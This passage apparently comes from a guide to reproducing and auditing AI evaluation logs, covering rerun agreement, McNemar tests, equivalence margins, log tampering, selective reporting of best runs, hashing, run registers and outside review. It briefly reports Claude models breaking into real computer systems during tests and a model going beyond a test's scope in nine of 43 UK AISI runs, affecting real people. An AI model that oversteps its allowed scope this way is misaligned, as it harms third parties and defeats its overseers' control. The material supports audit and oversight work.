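A rerun should match the logged output byte for byte when someone needs the exact text, such as an engineer looking for the software update that changed a reply or an auditor investigating how a model came to write a harmful sentence. This standard is rarely sensible for a whole test, because small numerical differences can change the wording of a correct answer.

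When replies are rescored with a fixed rule, every item should get the same mark as before. If even one mark changes, the replies or the scorer must be different. Requiring the same mark on every item also suits tests in which particular items matter. For a hospital testing a model on drug doses, a new correct answer about an adult's dose would not make up for a new mistake about a child's.

Requiring identical marks is too strict for most reruns, though. Verma's version of this standard allows some changes within a limit the evaluator declares in advance. If no more than 1 percent of items were allowed to go from right to wrong, all three models in the table would fail, although none of their scores fell by more than 0.1 points.

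For a published score, evaluators usually count a rerun as agreeing if its average is within a set margin of the original, especially at a temperature above zero. Most readers of a score of 82 percent want to know whether the test would give about 82 again. The evaluator should still report how many marks changed in each direction, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average.

### The same questions with two backends

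When Verma switched attention backends, both the text and the score changed. On the same 256 GSM8K questions, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 percent (231 correct) with FlashAttention and 92.6 percent (237 correct) with FlashInfer. Verma gives the totals but not the results for each question. The difference of 6 could come from as few as 6 changed results or as many as 44, if all 25 of the wrong answers with FlashAttention became right and 19 right answers became wrong.

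Suppose that 10 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The exact McNemar test uses only these 14 changed marks. If neither backend were better, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of 4 or fewer going from right to wrong would then be the same as the chance of 4 or fewer heads in 14 fair coin tosses, which is 9.0 percent. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.18. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not show a difference.

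The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, tried it in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At a 5 percent threshold, it gave a false alarm 2 percent of the time on average. They prefer the mid-p version, which would give a p-value of 0.12 here, and explain how to calculate it in SPSS and other packages.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the difference might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each question. In this example the difference is +1 for 10 questions, −1 for 4 and 0 for the other 242:

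```
average difference  = (10 − 4) / 256 = 0.0234
standard deviation  = 0.233
standard error      = 0.233 / √256 = 0.0146
95% interval        = 0.0234 ± 1.96 × 0.0146
                    = −0.5 to 5.2 percentage points
```

Other invented splits with the same two scores give quite different results:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Exact p-value | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
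| 10 | 4 | 0.18 | −0.5 to 5.2 |
| 25 | 19 | 0.45 | −2.7 to 7.4 |

An evaluator who has only the two scores can't tell these cases apart. Treating the runs as if they used different questions gives an interval from −2.5 to 7.2 points, which is wider than necessary if few marks changed. If the log records the mark for every item, the evaluator can do the paired calculation instead. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs the McNemar test and calculates an interval.

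### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

Suppose the evaluator has decided to accept a difference of up to 3 points in either direction. The interval from −0.5 to 5.2 includes 0, so the backends may be equally good. It also includes 5, so FlashInfer may be better by more than 3 points. The comparison therefore shows neither a difference nor agreement.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper treatment works as well as an established one. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that they can call the treatments equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin and includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

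Researchers often claim equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence, and 59 of them made this mistake. The same reasoning could lead someone to conclude that two backends agree when they were only tested on too few questions to detect a difference.

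The choice of interval can also affect the verdict. Schumi and Wittes (2011) write in *Through the looking glass* that equivalence trials typically use 90 percent intervals, which are narrower than 95 percent intervals. Axelsson notes that the European Medicines Agency has argued for 95 percent. In the backend example, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.1 to 4.7 points, so the result is inconclusive with either interval. When the choice would matter, the evaluator should make it before the rerun.

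It also helps to check beforehand whether the test has enough questions to show agreement. With 14 changed marks among 256 questions, the 95 percent interval fits inside the 3-point margin only if the changes split 7 to 7. Even if the backends were equally good, this would happen only 21 percent of the time. With all 1,319 GSM8K questions and the same rate of changed marks, the chance of showing agreement would be about 99 percent.

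A larger test can also show that a difference is real but unimportant. If the scores on the 1,319 questions differed by 1.5 points, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.8. FlashInfer would be slightly better, but the two would still agree within 3 points.

### Different questions and repeated runs

A score is uncertain because the test contains only some of the questions the evaluator could have asked, and because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

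Suppose a model takes the 200-item arithmetic test at a temperature above zero. It always answers the same 154 items correctly, always misses another 26, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 82 percent.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Variation between reruns on the same 200 items | 1.1 points |
| Choice of these 200 items instead of similar ones | 2.5 points |
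| Both together | 2.7 points |

Only the variation between reruns matters when checking whether a rerun reproduces the logged score. This variation affects both runs, so their scores would differ by more than 2 points about 15 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. An evaluator who allowed a 2-point margin and made a single rerun would wrongly suspect a problem in those cases.

The choice of items also matters if the question is how well the model does shop arithmetic in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark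 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In Verma's comparison of two backends, FlashInfer answered 6 more of the 256 questions correctly than FlashAttention. Reruns with the same backend changed only about two replies in 256, so the difference would probably recur on the same questions. The interval for the difference is wide, from −0.5 to 5.2 points, because another 256 questions might favour FlashAttention.

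To estimate the variation between reruns, the evaluator runs the same questions several times with the same settings. Wang recommends calculating the variance of each question's marks across runs, averaging these variances over all the questions and dividing by the number of questions. This gives the variance of the total score, and its square root is the standard error. The evaluator could instead take the standard deviation of the total scores, but this is less precise because five runs provide only five totals. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual marks.

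Wang's method assumes that the marks vary independently from question to question. A server fault that spoiled 30 replies in one run would break this assumption. If the totals vary much more than the method predicts from the individual marks, the evaluator should look for a cause that affected many questions at once.

Averaging several runs reduces the variation between reruns but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It can still make much smaller differences between models detectable. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator doesn't pair their marks on each question. Pairing the marks lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging them over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

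These calculations also treat the questions as independent. In a reading test, ten questions may be about the same passage, and one error in interpreting it may cause a model to miss all ten. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test of this kind.

Agent scores can vary far more between runs than the scores in the arithmetic example. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use tools, with the same 95 tasks and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9 percent (55 successful tasks) to 76.8 percent (73 tasks). A rerun 10 points below the logged score would not be unusual. Some of this variation comes from the judging model, which writes new grading criteria each time. An evaluator can measure how much by having the judge score the same stored replies several times.

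### Fixing the margin before the rerun

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the result can always find one wide enough to show agreement. In the backend example, the evaluator could report agreement within 5.5 points. The data make a larger difference unlikely, but nobody had decided beforehand that 5.5 points was small enough to ignore. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence.

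The best basis for a margin is the decision that depends on the score. If a company will release a model only if it scores at least 80 percent, and the logged score is 82, a drop of 3 points would reverse the decision, so a margin of 3 is too wide. With a logged score of 95, the same margin might be fine.

The margin can also be based on the variation that people already accept. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators, and sets the margin from the variation among the humans. An evaluator could set a margin from earlier reruns in the same way. This is realistic, but it gives less reliable tests wider margins, which makes it easier for a rerun to count as agreeing. For LiveMCPBench, the margin could be 10 points or more, and quite different models would then count as equivalent.

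The evaluator should write down the number of reruns along with the margin, because someone who keeps rerunning a test will probably get a score within the margin eventually.

Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons. If a new engine scores 2 points below the old one, and its successor 2 points below that, each change is within a 3-point margin but the total drop is 4 points. Axelsson warns that the same problem arises when researchers compare each new treatment only with the previous one. Comparing every new engine with the original log avoids this problem.

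### What to do about a mismatch

If the scores differ by more than the margin, or the result is inconclusive, the evaluator can check the possible causes in this order:

1. **Items.** Check that both runs used the same questions and targets, and that both averages cover the same number of items. If one run has marks for only 190 of the 200 items, compare those 190 first.
2. **Outputs.** Look for empty replies, errors and refusals. Then read the replies whose marks changed, which takes only a few minutes if there are 14. If the text is identical but the mark is different, the cause is in the scoring.
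3. **Scorer.** Apply one version of the scorer to both sets of replies. The extraction rule alone changed one of Verma's scores by almost 36 points.
4. **Output limit.** Compare the limits and the share of replies that reached them. With a limit of 256 tokens, Verma's two backends scored 53.1 and 54.7 percent, compared with over 90 percent at 512. The two lower scores are close to each other, but mainly because both runs cut off many replies.
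5. **Engine and model version.** Compare the two run records, including the backend, cache and numerical precision. Change one setting at a time and rerun the test.

The evaluator can usually complete the first four checks from the logs, without calling the tested model again. The fifth may require several full runs, so it makes sense to do it last.

In the fifth step, rerunning only the items whose marks changed would save money, but it could make the new setting seem to have fixed items that changed back by chance. Many of these items may be ones that the model gets right about half the time, and some of those will change back whatever the evaluator does. Rerunning all the items, or a random sample of them, avoids this mistake.

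If the original set-up is still available, the evaluator should also run it again several times. If those scores differ from each other as much as the logged score and the rerun score do, the disagreement may just be normal variation between runs. If the provider has retired the model, the evaluator may never find the cause, and should report both scores with their dates and describe the difference as unexplained.

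## Checking a log for alterations and missing runs

A rerun that agrees with the log supports the logged score, but reruns can be expensive and are often impossible once a provider has retired the model. The reader then has to rely on the log, and the people who wrote it may benefit from a good score. Suppose a company that sells a tutoring program supplies a log showing that its model scored 82 percent on the arithmetic test. A buyer can rescore the replies and recalculate the average, but neither check would reveal that someone had rewritten a few replies before sending the log, or that the company had run the test ten times and sent only the best log.

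### Inspect's edit history

Inspect's edit history keeps every mark that a reviewer has replaced by hand, along with the time and any name and reason the reviewer gave. If someone changes a mark for the pencil problem from 0 to 1 because the extractor had wrongly taken the 12, a later reader can see who did it and why. Inspect keeps a similar history for the tags and notes that people add to a log after the run.

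The edit history covers only changes made with Inspect's editing functions. An Inspect log is an ordinary file, and UK AISI's documentation includes a few lines of Python that read a log, let the user edit it and write it back to the same place. Using this code to change a wrong reply to "ANSWER: 39", and its mark to 1, adds nothing to the history. The history stores the author's name as plain text, so anyone can enter a colleague's name. UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, and this applies to the edit history too. The history is weak evidence in a dispute, though it is very useful to colleagues who trust each other.

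Inspect also lets a user mark items as invalid, for example because the isolated machine crashed. Inspect records the time and, optionally, the author and reason. If the log belongs to a set of evaluations that Inspect manages together, Inspect then retries it automatically. Retrying is sensible after a crash, but it can raise the score if someone invalidates only wrong answers. In the earlier example, the model always misses 26 of the 200 arithmetic items and gets another 20 right half the time, so a typical run has 36 wrong answers. If the evaluator repeats only those 36, the model will get about 5 right, and the score will rise from 82 to 84.5 percent. An auditor should ask for the log from before the retry and check which items the evaluator invalidated.

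### Hashes, chains, signatures and timestamps

A hash can reveal any later change to a log, but only if someone other than the log's owner has a copy of the hash. The company could email the buyer the hash on the evening of the run and send the log itself a month later, and the buyer could then check that the log's hash matches the one in the email.

A company that runs tests every week would have to send many hashes. It can instead chain its entries, so that each new hash depends on the previous one. In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, the company gets the next code by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the new score and keeping the last two digits.

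| Entry | Score | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 70 | 3 × 0 + 70 = 70 | 70 |
| Run 2 | 68 | 3 × 70 + 68 = 278 | 78 |
| Run 3 | 75 | 3 × 78 + 75 = 309 | 09 |

If someone later raises the second score to 72, the second code becomes 82 and the third becomes 21. Deleting run 2 changes the last code to 85. A buyer who wrote down 09 after the third run can detect either change by comparing that number with the log's last code. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because scores of 70, 69 and 72 also give a final code of 09. A real chain would use a method such as SHA-256, which does not have this weakness.

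The log's owner can still change an early entry and recalculate every later code, so a chain protects the entries only up to the last code an outsider holds. If the buyer has only the code for run 2, the company can delete run 3 without leaving any sign.

A digital signature connects a file to whoever signed it. The company keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file. If a contractor forwards the log, the buyer can check whether the contractor changed it. The company can still edit the log and sign it again, but if two signed versions of the same run turn up, it will find it hard to deny issuing both.

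To show when a log existed, the company can send the log's hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The service never sees the log, so this works for confidential tests too. If someone edits the log afterwards, its hash will no longer match the one in the timestamp, and the company can't get a new timestamp with the old date unless the service helps it cheat. However, a timestamp only shows that the file existed by that time, so the company could edit a month-old log in the morning and have it timestamped that afternoon. It is therefore best to send a hash as soon as a run ends and, if the run lasts for days, to send one every hour or so while it is running.

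All four methods protect a record whether or not it is true. If an employee types in a reply that the model never gave and then hashes the file, every later check will succeed. Honest mistakes can also get through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A hash of those instructions could have shown that nobody had changed them since the test, but not that they were wrong.

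### The best of ten runs

Leaving out whole runs is easier than altering one, and the published log can be perfectly genuine. Suppose a model's true score on a 200-question test is 70 percent. The company runs the test ten times with the same settings and publishes only the highest score. If every question has a 70 percent chance of a correct answer in every run, independently of the other questions and runs, the calculation is as follows:

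```
standard deviation of one score  = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.24 points
average maximum of ten scores    = 1.54 standard deviations above the mean
expected published score         = 70 + 1.54 × 3.24 = 75.0 percent
```

The figure of 1.54 comes from the normal distribution, which is a close approximation here. Even with two runs, the better score would average 71.8 percent.

The same result holds if the company draws 200 new questions for each run from a large collection on which the model averages 70 percent. On a fixed test, the gain is usually smaller because a model answers many questions the same way every time. If it always gets 120 right, always misses 40 and gets the other 40 right half the time, the standard deviation falls to 1.58 points and the best of ten runs averages 72.4 percent, which could still put the model ahead of a competitor.

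Rescoring the published log would confirm the 75 percent, because the replies in it did earn that score. A buyer who reran the test and got 70 percent still couldn't tell whether the company had selected its best run or been lucky, because under the first set of assumptions a single honest run scores 75 percent or more about 7 percent of the time.

Evaluators can also select runs without meaning to deceive anyone. They may abandon one run because the server seems slow and another because of an odd error message, and look less hard for faults in a run that went well. The log of the run they keep is a full record of that run but, like an SPSS syntax file, it covers only a selected part of the whole project. A list of all ten runs would be the counterpart of the SPSS journal.

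### Keeping track of every run

The company can register its runs by giving an outsider a plan before the first one. The plan specifies the model, the test items, the settings, the number of runs and how the company will calculate the published score from them, for example by averaging all the runs. If the plan lists ten runs and only nine logs arrive, the buyer can ask for the missing one.

Practice runs before registration don't bias the result as long as the registered runs are new draws, because their expected score is still 70 percent. But a company that holds the weights and has a repeatable set-up could find a random seed that happens to give 75 percent, register a single run with that seed and get 75 again. The outsider can prevent this by choosing the seed, or some of the questions, after the company has registered its plan.

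Numbering the runs makes gaps visible. A launch script can give each run the next number and write it to a chained register before the first call to the model, so that the register includes failed and cancelled runs. A buyer who receives only run 7 knows to ask about the first six. The buyer needs an up-to-date code from the chain to learn about any later runs.

Inspect does not number its runs this way. By default, the name of a log file consists of the time, the task and a unique ID, so deleting a log leaves no visible gap. A retry does keep the task ID of the original run, which lets an auditor connect the two files. The auditor should ask for the whole folder, including the logs of failed and interrupted runs. This command lists the cancelled ones:

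```
inspect log list --json --status cancelled
```

UK AISI's reference pages also describe a function that writes a list of all the logs in a folder. The list can include only logs that are still in the folder, so the function is most useful if someone runs it regularly and sends the hash of each list to an outsider.

A run on another computer could bypass the register. If the model is hosted, though, the provider will have a record of the requests. Ten runs of a 200-item test require at least 2,000 requests. If the published log accounts for 200 and the provider billed the company for 2,000, the buyer can ask about the other 1,800. The comparison is much easier if the company uses a separate account for the test, because the records would otherwise include other work. If the provider cooperates, an auditor can also match its records one by one with the request identifiers in an Inspect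 log. A company determined to cheat could open a second account. If the company being judged is also the provider, its request records are not independent evidence.

A company can lose track of some of its own logs. Anthropic disclosed three of its four cybersecurity incidents in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. These also came from tests with internet access, and Anthropic found them only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these without finding any more cases as serious. With a complete register of runs, a company can check how many transcripts a search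 has covered before it announces the result.

### Logs that outsiders cannot read in full

Some logs are unsuitable for publication. If the test questions become public, developers may train models on them, and a high score will then mean little. A test of recruitment software may contain real people's job applications, and a test of dangerous chemistry may contain replies that would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

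A company can publish part of a log and still let readers check how much is missing. It hashes each of the 200 items separately and sends the list of hashes to an outsider straight after the run. If 12 replies are dangerous, it later publishes the other 188 items in full. A reader can confirm that these 188 match their hashes and that the company has withheld exactly 12. However, a reader could work out a short withheld reply by hashing "ANSWER: 1", "ANSWER: 2" and so on until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each item before hashing it, and it can give the strings for the 12 withheld items to a reviewer it trusts.

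The public still can't tell whether the missing material would change its view, but withheld material did change the view of one group of reviewers at METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers had the internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful check of the public version would have left a reader with too favourable a view of the monitoring. The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

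Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report. They could judge its reasoning and examples, but they did not have the wider access to the company's information that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

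The same report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to 2 or how uncertain the company was.

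A reviewer who can't publish the evidence can at least tell readers how much depends on it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier assessment of four companies, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements take a few lines and tell readers where they are relying on the reviewer's judgement instead of evidence they can check.

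### Runs by outsiders

When an outsider tests a model, the company that made it can't edit the replies or discard a bad run. UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of them, with effects on real people and organisations. The total matters as much as the nine cases, because a reader who saw only some of the runs might have seen none of the nine. The chance of that would have been 29 percent with five runs chosen at random, and a company choosing the five could have left out all nine.

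The incident also shows the harm such tests can do. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in these tests. UK AISI has since changed that practice. Outsiders still depend on the company to provide the right model. They can partly check this by sending some of the same questions to the version on sale, but that won't reveal small differences.

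Assessing a company through close access takes a lot of work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for an assessment of one question about one company, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

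METR took no payment from Anthropic for this assessment, although it used free tokens. This helps its independence, but someone else has to pay for the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR keeps a log that another team could use to repeat its tests, the public doesn't have to rely as much on METR's word.

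Giving an outsider a full log also creates another place it could be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses and has since spent more on security.

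Hardware attestation could replace some of this trust in people. Certain processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor hashes the program when it loads. After the run, it signs this hash and the hash of the log with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the hash of the harness both sides agreed on. If they match, the agreed harness produced the log, and nobody has altered it since. The company can keep its weights secret, and the buyer can withhold the questions until the run starts.

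For this, the company needs suitable processors, and both sides have to trust the manufacturer. They also have to inspect the harness and agree on an exact version, because even a small update changes its hash. Calls to a hosted judging model or a live website leave the protected area, so the statement does not cover what happens outside it. Even with attestation, the company could run the evaluation ten times and show only the best log, so it would have to register its runs as well.
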